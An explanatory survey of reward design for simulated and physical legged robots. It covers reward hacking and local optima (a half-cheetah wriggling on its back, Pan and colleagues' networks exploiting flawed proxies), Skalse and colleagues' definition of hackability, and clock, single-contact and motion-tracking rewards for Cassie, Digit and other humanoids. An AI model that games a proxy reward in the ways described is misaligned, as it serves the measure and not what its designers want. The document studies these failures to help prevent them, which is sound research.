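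### A half-cheetah on its back

The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged body that can move only forward and backward in a vertical plane, and it is rewarded for its forward speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) shows a half-cheetah that learned to push itself along while lying on its back.

Irpan offers a "best guess" about how this happened. During early random movements, falling forward earned more than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward every time. A strong push then turned the fall into a flip, which earned slightly more. Once the policy was flipping reliably, it kept landing on its back, and from there wriggling forward was easier to learn than getting up and running. Every change raised the reward. Because the algorithm learns from what the current policy does, it also had fewer and fewer upright attempts to learn from.

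Irpan distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which the unintended behaviour scores higher than the intended one. A half-cheetah scores higher running on its feet than wriggling on its back, so the training that produced the wriggling had reached a poor local optimum. Irpan considers such failures much more common than reward hacking.

This half-cheetah didn't learn to run because it searched too little, and more varied starting positions or more exploration might have helped. But more search can also lead to a movement that scores far higher than running. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention another half-cheetah, from 2021, that learned to cartwheel in the same task. It beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

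### Which cases a better reward would cure

| Case | Cause | Repair | Would a better reward cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall creatures | Wrong quantity measured: speed from falling counted as locomotion | Let the body settle before the test | Yes, though Sims changed the starting state instead |
| Diving quadruped | Wrong quantity measured: speed along the body | Project the velocity onto the ground | Yes |
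| Circling bicycle | Progress counted in one direction only | Subtract lost progress, or use a potential | Yes |
| Hooked legs | Simulator error | Correct the physics | Only for this particular slide |
| Half-cheetah on its back | Poor local optimum | Explore more, or vary the starting states | Not by itself, since running already scores higher |

The causes can overlap. A dive lasts less than a second, so a robot that could walk would probably have earned more over a whole episode, even with the faulty measurement. But Smith and colleagues' robot could not walk yet, and its reward rose as it tipped forward. The half-cheetah started in much the same way, but it really did move forward when it fell, so its designer had no faulty measurement to correct.

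To tell a bad reward from a bad search, a designer can compare the returns of the strange behaviour and the intended one. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the training failed to find it, and the designer can look at exploration, the discount or the starting states. If it scores lower, the fault lies in the reward or the simulator, and running both behaviours in a more accurate simulator can help show which. The designer needs an example of the intended behaviour before the robot has learned it, but a model-based controller or a hand-made gait can provide one, even if it is clumsy.

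Potential-based shaping is a natural remedy for a poor local optimum. If the potential were higher when the half-cheetah was upright, it would gain reward for getting up and lose that reward when it fell. The best policy would stay the same, and the algorithm would have a better chance of finding it.

### How closely a proxy has to match

In all five cases somebody saw the problem and could name a remedy. A designer would prefer to know in advance that a proxy is safe. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected return under the true reward. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with:

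J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They may disagree about ties, so a proxy can rank two policies equally when one is actually better.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot's owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding the bedroom equally makes the proxy unhackable, because cleaning one room then never scores higher than cleaning two.

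The cleaning robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but once policies can act at random, almost every proxy becomes hackable. A walking example with invented numbers illustrates this. The proxy is distance, while the true value also accounts for wear and safety.

| Policy | Distance | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Fall at once | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffle | 6 | 3 |
| Walk | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin, then walk or fall | 5 | 5 |

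Distance, the proxy, ranks falling, shuffling and walking in the same order as true value does. But a coin toss between walking and falling is worse than shuffling by distance and better by true value. Shuffling is 60 per cent of the way from falling to walking by distance, but only 30 per cent by true value, so the rankings differ for any coin that gives a chance of walking between those two figures. To prevent this for every such coin, the proxy would have to put each policy at the same fraction of the way from worst to best as the true reward does.

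Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for tasks with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives all policies the same return, which gives the robot nothing to learn from. The same result holds among policies that already score close to the best on the proxy. If the designer has only a finite list of policies to choose from, however, there is always a useful proxy that does not copy the true ranking.

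A designer who rewards progress leaves things out on purpose, so a progress reward is almost always hackable by this definition. That includes both the formula that made Schulman and colleagues' biped run smoothly and the one that made the A1 dive, so the definition can't help a designer choose between them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition also covers policies nobody would train, such as one that tosses a coin to decide whether the robot falls over. The result rules out a general proof that a simplified reward is safe, but leaves open how often simplified rewards fail in practice.

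### More capable learners

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy, then scored them on a separate true reward. They also varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

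For five of the nine proxies, larger networks had a lower true reward. For four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

One traffic task involved cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true reward was for short journeys, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let the car they controlled merge, which slightly slowed the others. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway went faster, but the people in the stopped car made no progress on their journey.

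Other ways of strengthening the learner sometimes lowered the true reward too. In Riverraid, longer training with too small a penalty for jerky movement first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true one. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic policy finer control over acceleration, its proxy reward hardly changed but its true reward fell.

Pan and colleagues deliberately chose flawed proxies, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. None of the tasks involved a robot. More capable learners can also do better. In one test, which rewarded a Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew more skilfully and scored more points in the game. Some policies, however, found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without doing anything. In locomotion, Wang and colleagues found that with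 deeper networks, a humanoid walked to its goal instead of throwing itself at it.

A stronger learner is more likely to find whichever behaviour scores highest, so it seems to help only when that is the intended behaviour, as with running compared with wriggling. A designer usually doesn't know whether the intended behaviour scores highest, because nobody has seen the highest-scoring policy yet.

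Checking beforehand that the proxy correlates with the true reward does not guarantee that training on the proxy will improve the true reward. Pan and colleagues took policies from early in training and from the end, and measured the correlation over 30 runs of each. It was positive in most cases, including ones where training on the proxy lowered the true reward.

They also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller network that a person had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by the probability that it rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Scores ranged from 45 to 89 per cent, and each of the three detectors scored below 60 on at least one of the five tests. Each test included only 10 to 23 policies.

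### A less strict definition

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) responds to the strictness of Skalse and colleagues' definition by starting from a base policy, such as a controller that already works. A proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking then means that the policy with the highest proxy return does worse than the base policy under the true reward:

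J₁(best policy for the proxy) < J₁(base policy)

If shuffling is the base policy in the table above, training on distance would not count as hacking, because walking covers the most distance and has a true value of 10, compared with 3 for shuffling. The coin toss no longer matters, because it is not the best policy for the proxy. The circling bicycle would count as hacking. If the base policy is a wobbly rider who usually reaches the goal, rewarding each metre of approach looks sensible on those rides, but without discounting, the best policy for that reward is to keep circling.

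The A1's dive shows the weakness of any check that uses only the situations a base policy encounters. Speed along the body and speed over the ground agree almost perfectly when a base policy walks with a level trunk. They differ only when the nose drops, which a good walking controller rarely allows, so a better base policy provides less evidence about how the proxy behaves during a fall.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the newer definition and proves that, when a proxy reward is repaired with feedback, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the base policy under the true reward. This guarantee is valuable if the base policy is a proven walking controller, but if the base policy is an untrained network that falls within a second, a robot that shuffles, hops or crawls would also satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee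 also applies only to the best policy for the repaired reward, and training may produce a much worse one, as it did with the half-cheetah on its back.

### Whether watching the robot is enough

Engineers who train walking robots could fairly reply that none of this theory has hindered their work much. It is easy to notice when a robot dives onto its head, and Smith and colleagues removed the problem by changing how they measured one quantity. People know what walking looks like and can judge a gait from a few seconds of video. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* itself says that, with some care, reward hacking has so far usually been avoidable in practice.

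It is hard to say how common such failures are. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so their collection shows how varied the failures are but not how often they occur. They also point out that researchers tend to fix the bug, rerun the experiment and leave the failure out of the paper. Published successes therefore make the process look smoother than it was.

The reply works well for the five cases here, which all look absurd on video, but it is weaker for faults that aren't visible. A policy that overheats a knee motor can look the same as one that doesn't. A policy that relies on slightly wrong simulated friction can look fine until someone runs it on a real floor. Video of Reda and colleagues' walker in its usual starting postures would not have shown how badly it did from more varied ones.

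Even when designers see the problem, their first fix may not work. Krčah's second scoring rule failed in a new way, and Irpan repeats a similar secondhand story about a simulated robot hand. Its designers rewarded it for driving a nail into a hole, and it punched the nail. They added a reward for picking up the hammer, and it picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. Locomotion engineers have also had to deal with obviously wrong gaits, such as two-footed hopping on the biped Digit.

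Designers now often let a program, rather than a person watching the robot, decide when to make training harder and which of many policies to keep. If the program's measure has the same kind of gap as the reward, a bad policy can score well on both, as happened with a humanoid in 2026.

An acceptable gait also doesn't guarantee that a stronger learner's gait will be acceptable, as Pan and colleagues found with their traffic networks. An engineer who enlarges the network, lengthens the training or gives the robot stronger motors after approving a gait has to watch the new policy as carefully as the first.

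## Cassie and Digit: how much of the gait the reward must describe

The humanoid Digit learned to hop on both feet, which nobody wanted, because its reward specified a velocity and a heading but not a gait, and hopping achieved both. Its designers had measured the right thing, and the simulator had no bug to exploit. Researchers at Oregon State University have tried two ways of preventing unwanted gaits and tested both on physical robots. One puts the rhythm of the gait into the reward, and the other adds as little as possible to the command to move.

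### A clock in the reward

Cassie is a pair of robotic legs with ten motorised joints. In *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020) trained it to walk, run, hop, gallop and skip without giving it recorded movements to copy. They considered a recording too narrow, because it captures little of the variation a gait needs when conditions change, and a reward only for moving forward too loose, because the resulting behaviour varies enormously between policies.

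Their reward relies on a simple difference between the two phases of a step. A foot in swing moves but does not press on the ground, while a foot in stance presses on the ground but does not move. A clock value φ runs from 0 to 1 over each cycle and then starts again. In simplified form, the reward for one foot is:

R = −S(φ) q_force − (1 − S(φ)) q_speed

S(φ) is 1 during the part of the cycle set aside for swing and 0 during the part set aside for stance. The robot therefore loses reward for pressing on the ground during swing and for moving the foot during stance. It can swing the foot as fast as it likes and push as hard as it needs to, because the formula ignores speed during swing and force during stance. Both measurements lie between 0 and 1:

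q_force = 1 − exp(−F²/100)

q_speed = 1 − exp(−2v²)

If F is in newtons, a force of 10, about the weight of a litre of water, gives a penalty of 0.63. A foot speed of 1 metre per second gives a penalty of 0.86. S changes gradually between 0 and 1 because Siekmann and colleagues treat the exact start and end of each phase as uncertain. They found that this smoothing made learning more stable.

Both feet use the same formula, but one foot's clock can run ahead of the other's. An offset of half a cycle produces walking, no offset produces hopping, and offsets in between produce a gallop. Skipping needs four phases per cycle instead of two. The designer also chooses how much of the cycle each foot spends in swing. If the feet are half a cycle apart and each spends 40 per cent of the cycle in swing, both are on the ground for 20 per cent of the cycle. Raising the swing share to 60 per cent puts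 both feet in the air for 20 per cent of the cycle, which makes the gait a run.

The formula does not specify foot height, step length or knee bend. Other terms penalise errors in velocity and heading, abrupt changes of command, high torque and pelvis shaking. In the version for a policy that can perform several gaits, the clock terms have a weight of 0.4, the command terms 0.3 and the smoothness terms 0.1.

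### One cycle of walking

Suppose each foot spends half the cycle in swing and the feet are half a cycle apart.

| Part of the cycle | Left foot | Right foot | What costs reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Swing | Stance | Force on the left foot, speed of the right foot |
| 0.5 to 1 | Stance | Swing | Speed of the left foot, force on the right foot |

A robot that walks in time with the clock loses no reward. In the first half of the cycle, its left foot is in the air and its right foot is still, and in the second half the reverse is true.

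Suppose the robot hops forward on both feet at 1 metre per second. While it is on the ground, the penalty is about 1 because the foot that should be swinging carries weight. While it is in the air, the penalty is 0.86 because the foot that should be planted moves at 1 metre per second. If the robot spends half its time in the air, the average penalty is about 0.9. Standing still gives a penalty of 1 throughout, because one foot is always pressing on the ground when it should be swinging.

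The next table compares the average penalties, before weighting, for a clock set to walking and one set to hopping. It ignores the smoothing.

| Movement | Walking clock | Hopping clock |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, in time with the clock | 0 | 1 |
| Hopping, in time with the clock | 0.9 | 0 |
| Standing still | 1 | 1 |

Changing one number, the offset between the legs, thus reverses the ranking of walking and hopping.

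The reward also penalises a good walk that is out of step with the clock. If the robot swings its right foot when it should swing its left, both feet incur nearly the full penalty, about 2 in total. Under this formula, a steady walk half a cycle out of step scores worse than a hop. The policy therefore needs the clock as an input. Without it, the same posture would earn different rewards at different times, and nothing in the policy's input would account for the difference. Siekmann and colleagues supply the clock as two sine waves, one for each leg, along with the share of the cycle each phase takes up.

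### Six behaviours on a physical robot

Each policy trained on 150 million time steps, or about 43 days of simulated movement at 40 commands per second. Training took between 24 and 36 hours. Siekmann and colleagues varied the simulated friction, slope, joint damping and masses, then ran the policies on the physical Cassie. The robot stood, walked, ran, hopped, galloped and skipped.

Siekmann and colleagues also ran outdoor tests of a policy trained on several gaits. Cassie had no information about the ground ahead, but it hopped on and off a pavement, walked with one foot up on a kerb, ran over small bumps and went down five stairs in a running gait. On the stairs and the pavement, its feet sometimes slipped off small ledges or settled to match the slope of the ground. A robot copying exact foot positions might have resisted these adjustments, but the clock reward specifies only when each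 foot should press on the ground and when it should move. The tests are presented as video, without success rates, so they are good evidence that the gaits work outside a laboratory but weak evidence of how reliable they are.

Teaching one policy all these gaits was harder than teaching each separately. When both the offset and the phase lengths varied during training, some policies walked lopsidedly when the clock was set to hopping, and others blended several gaits into one. Siekmann and colleagues added a penalty for having the feet far apart during hopping, and another for standing with the feet apart or changing commands abruptly, though a policy trained only to hop had needed neither. Apparently, the rhythm that specified a single gait could not by itself keep several gaits distinct, at least with this learning algorithm.

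### A humanoid that hopped instead of walking

Digit has arms as well as legs, and 20 motors. van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, suspected that clocks and recordings were constraining such robots unnecessarily. After a shove, a robot may need to put a foot down at once, even if the clock schedules that step for later. So they started with reward terms for following commands and added others only when they saw a fault in the trained policies.

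The first terms compared the robot's velocity, heading and tilt with the commanded ones. For walking, the velocity terms were:

r = 0.15 exp(−5(v_x − c_x)²) + 0.15 exp(−5(v_y − c_y)²)

Here v is the actual velocity and c is the commanded velocity, with x for forward and y for sideways. When the reward included only these terms and those for heading and tilt, Digit moved by jumping on both feet. Jumping keeps the trunk upright and covers the same distance as walking, so the reward did not penalize it.

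Van Marum and colleagues found five changes that each produced walking instead of hopping: a reward for keeping the body at a steady height, a clock, a reward for changes in foot contact, a reward for having one foot on the ground, and a different amount of random exploration during training. The last change doesn't alter the reward, which suggests that the hop came partly from how the robot explored during training, and that walking earned about as much reward as hopping, or more, under the original terms.

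*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018) describes a competition to make a simulated human skeleton run using muscles. One team's first runners jumped like kangaroos. The team suspected poor exploration, so it made the policy hold each command for several time steps. The policy then walked on alternate legs with no change to the reward. But it still never bent one of its knees, and the team had to add a reward for knee bending, which also made training much faster. Better exploration can remove a hop, but the designer may still have to describe part of the gait in the reward.

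### Rewarding a single foot on the ground

Van Marum and colleagues chose the reward for single-foot contact because they found it the most reliable and least restrictive of the five, and it needed no tuning. When the command is to move, it is:

r = 0.1 if exactly one foot touched the ground at any time in the last 0.2 seconds, and 0 otherwise

People walking normally have both feet on the ground for a moment in each step, as one foot lands before the other leaves. Without the 0.2-second grace period, the robot would lose reward whenever both feet were down and might learn to avoid those moments. Digit's policy issues 50 commands a second, so the grace period covers ten of them. If the robot hops with both feet landing and leaving exactly together, it never has just one foot on the ground. Hopping this way throughout a 16-second episode, it would lose 0.1 at each of 800 time steps, or 80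 in total. Perfect velocity tracking over the same time would earn 240.

The rule lets the robot choose when to step, how long each step lasts and which foot goes first. It allows running as long as the time in the air is shorter than the grace period. Read literally, it also allows hopping on one leg. An additional loss term discourages this by favouring mirror-image movements of the left and right legs, as in the method of Yu and colleagues, and another term penalises short hops.

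When the command is to stand, Van Marum and colleagues keep the contact term constant, whatever the feet do. They decided against rewarding the robot for having both feet on the ground because this would penalise it for lifting a foot, which it may need to do after a hard push. A robot coming to a stop would also plant both feet in the nearest position available, even if another step would leave it more stable.

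Digit learned to stand on two feet anyway, because most of the other terms score higher when it keeps still. The velocity terms are also stricter during standing, because they use the size of the error instead of its square. A drift of 0.1 metres per second reduces each term's score from 1 to 0.61, while the walking formula would reduce it only to 0.95. Stepping in place rocks the body and lowers the reward, but far less than a fall would.

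### The other terms

These terms were enough for standing and walking in simulation. Van Marum and colleagues added eight more to improve the movement's style and help it transfer to the physical robot.

| Term | Weight | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Body height | 0.05 | Body rises or sinks between commands |
| Time each foot spends in the air | 1.0, at landing only | Steps too quick |
| Foot orientation | 0.05 | Feet not pointing straight ahead |
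| Foot position when standing | 0.05 | Awkward stance |
| Arm position | 0.03 | Stray arm movements, arms hitting the body |
| Acceleration of the body | 0.1 | Jerky movement |
| Change between commands | 0.02 | Abrupt motor commands |
| Torque | 0.02 | Wasted effort |

Each time a foot lands, the air-time reward is t − 0.4, where t is the number of seconds the foot was off the ground. A step of 0.3 seconds loses 0.1 and a step of 0.5 seconds gains 0.1. If each foot lifts off as the other lands, the quick steps lose about 0.33 per second and the slow ones gain 0.2. The contact term is worth 5 per second, so the air-time term is a small incentive by comparison, despite its large weight. Van Marum and colleagues suggest that the quick steps may have been a local optimum, in which case a small incentive could be enough to move the policy away from them.

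Digit's progress did not depend on its arms, as was also true of the flailing humanoid that Heess and colleagues trained, so the designers of Digit's reward had to describe what the arms should do. They kept the description loose so that the robot could still use its arms to balance.

Van Marum and colleagues call the result "minimally constraining", which is fair if it means that the reward contains no schedule for the feet. But the finished reward table has a dozen rows, and the designers still had to specify the height of the body, the direction of the feet and the posture of the arms. They say that the list may not be minimal, and that it is unclear whether the style terms make up for gaps in the first few terms or for the algorithm's failure to optimise those terms fully.

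### Pushing the physical robot

To compare controllers fairly, van Marum and colleagues built a device that pulls on the robot with a rope. A hanging weight sets the force, and electromagnets release it after a fixed time. They attached the rope 122 centimetres above the ground and pulled Digit forward, backward and to each side while it stood, with forces of 79 to 214 newtons lasting 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. The strongest force was about half the robot's weight. Unopposed, it would accelerate the robot to about 2.4 metres per second, a jogging pace, in half a second.

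They tested a policy trained with the single-contact reward, one trained with the clock reward of Siekmann and colleagues, and the model-based controller Agility supplied with the robot. The single-contact policy withstood forward and backward pushes better than the clock policy, as its designers had expected. It was less consistent against sideways pushes, withstanding them better from one side than the other and sometimes surviving a stronger push after failing a weaker one.

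Part of that pattern may be chance. Each combination of force and duration got at most five trials, and the researchers stopped at the first fall to protect the robot. But a policy can also handle a hard push better than a milder one. The hard push might make it step at once, while the milder one might leave it trying to recover with its feet in place until it is too late to step. In either case, an engineer who tested only the hardest push would have overestimated the policy.

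The single-contact policy also failed completely at the strongest and longest backward push. Van Marum and colleagues suspected that the cause was the pushes used in training, which had forces of 200 to 800 newtons but lasted only one time step, or 0.02 seconds. The change in speed depends on the impulse, which is force multiplied by duration. Impulses ranged from 4 to 16 newton-seconds in training and from about 16 to 107 in the test, so the strongest training push was about equal to the weakest test push.

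They trained a new policy with pushes of 20 to 200 newtons lasting 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and held each command for longer. They did not change the reward. The new policy survived every push in the original test. It then withstood pushes in all directions of 258 newtons for 0.5 seconds, the most the device could deliver.

This weakens the case that the reward was what mattered for recovery. Changing the simulated pushes improved the policy at least as much as replacing the clock, and van Marum and colleagues report no clock policy trained with the longer pushes. Such a policy might have done just as well. Under Krakovna and colleagues' broad definition, the pushes were part of the specification all along, and the first version included none that lasted half a second.

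### Speed, drift and energy

In the next test, the researchers commanded each controller to walk at 1 metre per second for ten seconds and measured the distance. The clock policy was the most accurate, averaging 1.04 metres per second. The single-contact policy averaged 1.13 and Agility's controller 0.74.

In simulation, the single-contact policy had walked slightly slower than commanded, so the overshoot appeared only on the physical robot. The clock policy also sped up on the physical robot, but by a third as much. Van Marum and colleagues suggest that the fixed rhythm may help a policy transfer. This makes sense because a robot's speed is its step length times its step frequency, and the clock holds the frequency steady even if the real floor or motors differ from the simulated ones. However, they tested only one policy of each kind.

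To measure drift, they told the robot to turn on the spot at 0.5 radians per second inside a circle about 60 centimetres wide, and measured how far its feet strayed outside. After 30 seconds, or about two and a half turns, Agility's controller had drifted by up to 2 metres. A safety tether held it back in some of those trials, so it might have drifted further without one. Both learned policies drifted much less. In the one-second test, though, the clock policy drifted most, because its clock signals changed suddenly when it switched from standing to walking, and its feet reacted. The retrained policy drifted least at every duration.

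The learned policies also turned through the commanded angle more accurately than Agility's controller, but the reward may not be the reason. The policies followed a target heading, whereas Agility's controller followed a turning speed, so its errors could accumulate.

The two learned policies used at least 33 joules per metre more than Agility's controller, and they stamped audibly. The energy figures are estimates based on torques the robot calculated. Van Marum and colleagues think the policies may have learned to brace for a push at every step, since a push could come at any moment in training.

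The reward offers a simpler explanation. The torque term, as printed, is:

r = 0.02 exp(−0.02 × average torque as a fraction of the maximum)

Running every motor at full torque instead of none would lower the reward by about 0.0004 per time step. An error of only 0.02 metres per second in forward speed lowers it nearly as much. Earlier experiments showed that a strong enough energy penalty can determine the gait, but this one was too weak to do so. The designers said their next reward would put more emphasis on gentle landings.

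Nobody measured the retrained policy's speed or energy use, because an experiment damaged the robot shortly before the paper was due. It is therefore unknown whether this policy, which resisted pushes best, stamped harder or more softly than the other controllers.

### A predictable rhythm or freedom to recover

The robot can still take a recovery step that breaks the clock's rhythm. In the version for several gaits, a robot that does everything right earns a reward of 1 per time step. An emergency step that is completely out of rhythm reduces this by up to 0.8 per time step, so a step lasting 0.3 seconds loses at most about 10. A fall with two and a half seconds left in the episode loses up to 100. If training includes pushes that the robot can survive only by breaking rhythm, it can therefore earn more reward by learning to break it. Park and colleagues saw something similar in their simulated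 characters, which shortened their steps after a push even though the reward favoured the original stride.

The stronger objection to the clock is that its reward discourages a standing robot from stepping to recover from a shove. Siekmann and colleagues represent standing as a cycle with almost no swing, during which the reward penalizes foot movement. The designer must also decide what the clock signals should do when the robot starts or stops, and the drift in the one-second test shows how a poor choice affects the robot.

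Giving the policy a clock makes its gait easy to adjust. The walking policy that Unitree released for its G1 takes a clock with a stride period of 0.8 seconds. Williams, Ramesh and Visser (2026), in *FlowStride*, changed that period without retraining and found that the simulated robot walked stably at any setting from 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. At the same commanded speed, its strides were 40 per cent shorter with a period of 0.6 seconds than with 1.0. A policy trained with the single-contact reward has no such setting, because it determines its own rhythm.

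Some designers let the policy adjust the clock that times its steps. *Contrastive Representation Learning for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) lets the policy change the clock's speed and shift the timing of each foot, and rewards it for landing its feet on the adjusted schedule. The policy can therefore step early and still earn the reward by moving the scheduled step forward.

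A designer can also use the reward to describe how the robot should recover its balance. *AnSER* (2026) defines a region in which the robot can regain its balance using its ankles alone. Outside that region the robot loses 2 per time step, but it can gain up to 20 for choosing a step that brings it back to its planned motion. Taken alone, these terms would give a higher total for a well-placed recovery step than for never needing one, so the method relies on its other rewards, for following the plan, to keep the robot from leaving the region just to collect the recovery reward. This gives the designer control over how the robot recovers, but it adds another formula that could go wrong.

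For a robot that carries boxes through a crowded workplace, freedom to step seems worth more than an exact cadence, because a fall does more harm than a speed error of a tenth. The clock is more useful when a robot has to switch gaits on command, since it lets the designer specify which gait the policy should use. The Digit tests do not show which approach is better for either robot, because the pushes used in training affected recovery so much.

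### What the command asks for

Even with good gait terms, Digit could move strangely if the command didn't suit the task. In *No More Marching*, Dugar, Gadde and colleagues (2025) studied short moves, such as taking two steps back and turning to face a shelf. Controllers that follow velocity commands tend to march through such moves, taking many small regular steps.

Dugar and colleagues kept the style terms from the earlier Digit reward and replaced the velocity terms. They imagined a ring of points with a radius of 1 metre attached to the robot, and an identical ring at the target. The reward depends on the average squared distance, d, between matching points:

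r = exp(−0.2d), where d = (distance to target)² + 2(1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle the robot still has to turn. A robot that is 1 metre away but faces the right way has d = 1 and earns 0.82. One that is in the right place but has to turn 90 degrees has d = 2 and earns 0.67. A single number covers both errors, and the robot can reduce them together by turning as it walks.

In simulation, the new policy used 37 per cent less energy, 44 per cent less time and 33 per cent fewer steps than the better-tuned version of Agility's controller. A learned planner that sent velocity commands to the earlier Digit policy used slightly more energy and steps than Agility's controller. The physical robot completed about 90 per cent of 72 moves, and its failures were mostly falls on the harder ones. The marching therefore came from commanding a velocity when the job was to reach a place, and reducing it required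 no change to the reward terms for the feet.

### Gait terms in 2025 and 2026

Most recent humanoid rewards still describe the steps in some way. *TactileStep* (2026) notes that many humanoid controllers use a fixed clock to assign each foot to swing or stance. *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) rewards the robot whenever a foot's contact with the ground matches its phase, and *Mind Your Steps* (2026) makes each foot swing within an allotted period.

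Ghansah, An and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, combine a clock with an unusually large reward for following commands. They first train a policy on a simplified model of the Unitree G1, which treats the body as a single rigid mass, and then train a second policy to copy the movements that the first one generates. The main terms for the first policy are:

| Term | Weight | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
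| Forward and sideways velocity | 16 | Match the command |
| Turning speed | 8 | Match the command |
| Hand position | 10 | Swing the arms in a set pattern |
| Body height and tilt | 5 | Stay upright at a set height |
| Contact when standing | 4 | Keep both feet on the ground |
| Step period | −2.5 | Keep to the normal rhythm |
| Take-off threshold | −10 | Lift the foot at the usual point in the cycle |

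Departing from the normal timing reduces the policy's reward only slightly. Lengthening the step period by 20 per cent lowers it by 0.625 per time step, and lifting the foot a tenth of a cycle early lowers it by 0.1. Matching the commanded velocity earns up to 16, so the policy can change its rhythm when that helps it keep up.

The most important gait rule is built into the simplified simulator and does not appear in the table. It fixes the two legs exactly half a cycle apart, so the feet cannot land together and the robot cannot learn Digit's hop. Anyone who read only the reward would conclude that training alone had produced the alternating steps.

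On the physical G1, the finished controller walked and ran at up to 2 metres per second backward and 2.8 forward. It also hopped on one leg on sand when given a separate hopping command. Ghansah and colleagues leave comparisons with other controllers, and tests with individual parts of the method removed, to future work, so their results show that a robot with prescribed timing can be agile, but not how much the timing terms contributed.

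Designers still disagree about how to reward standing. *FORGE* awards 4 for two feet on the ground and 1 for one foot, so a robot taking a recovery step loses 3 points of reward per time step while its foot is in the air. *Architecture Is All You Need* also rewards keeping both feet on the ground, as does *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026), whose robot has to stand steadily while it works with its hands. *SSR* (2026) instead copies the choice made for Digit. Its single-support term has the same 0.2-second window and stays constant when the command is to stand.

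*SSR* also shows that a gait term may need to change from one robot to another. Digit stepped too quickly, so its designers rewarded keeping a foot in the air for more than 0.4 seconds. *SSR* uses the same figure but penalises longer air times. Its method uses recordings of people walking, so the contact term is only one of several influences on the gait. Its physical robot, an AgiBot X2, covered 1.3 kilometres of stairs, platforms and rough ground in 40 minutes without a misstep.

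Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, cut the reward to fewer than ten terms, where many designers use more than 20. Some of those terms still describe the feet. They set a target height for the swinging foot and penalize feet that cross or aren't parallel.

*STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) is the clearest counterexample. Its reward covers forward motion, falls, the posture of the trunk and upper body, turning and abrupt commands, but has no term for the feet. Two simulated humanoids, the G1 and the Booster T1, learned to walk with it after about 13 minutes of experience. Adding a built-in generator of alternating foot movements hardly changed the learning time.

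Stiff joint control, which made the effect of each command more predictable, probably also helped, as did an algorithm that learned from a mirror image of the robot's experience as well as the original. The task was narrow too, since the robots only had to go straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second on a simulated floor. Bohlinger and Peters counted a run as successful if the robot stayed up and moved fast enough. A steady hop would also pass this test, though their pictures show both robots walking. A gait term is therefore not always necessary, but a designer who leaves it out has to watch the robot to see which gait it has learned.

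## Supplying what the reward leaves out: human motion, human choices, language models and constraints

Digit's reward ended up with a dozen terms, each with a weight to set by hand. Other designers fill in the missing part of the specification with recordings of people walking, people's choices between video clips, reward code from a language model, or a boundary that the robot must not cross. These sources can save a lot of tuning, but each contains choices of its own, which a robot can exploit or be held back by.

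### Following a recording

The characters in *DeepMimic* and the RAI Institute's Atlas both learned by tracking. The reference motion gives a target for each joint at each moment, and the reward shrinks as the joint strays from its target. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

r = 0.15 Σ [exp(−4e²) + exp(−20e²)]

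Here e is one joint's error in radians, and the sum covers both hips and both knees, but each knee counts only while its leg is swinging. The bracket equals 2 for a perfect match, 1.30 for an error of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and 0.37 for an error of 0.5. The first exponential falls off slowly as the error grows, so reducing a large error still increases the reward. The second falls off quickly, so it rewards precision once the joint is close to its target.

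Wu and colleagues compute their targets from a sine wave. Many designers instead use motion capture, which records how a person or an animal moves, and then fit the recording to the robot's proportions. The fitted motion can include movements the robot cannot physically perform.

Tracking specifies timing as well as style. Like a clock in the reward, it penalises a robot for stepping early to recover from a shove, even if a person would have taken the same step.

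### A classifier that scores style

An adversarial motion prior keeps the style and drops the timetable. The method came from computer graphics, and Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, brought it to a physical robot, the four-legged Unitree A1. They trained a second network, the discriminator, on pairs of successive states. It learns to output 1 when a pair comes from the recording and −1 when it comes from the policy. Its output D then sets a style reward:

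r_style = max(0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4)

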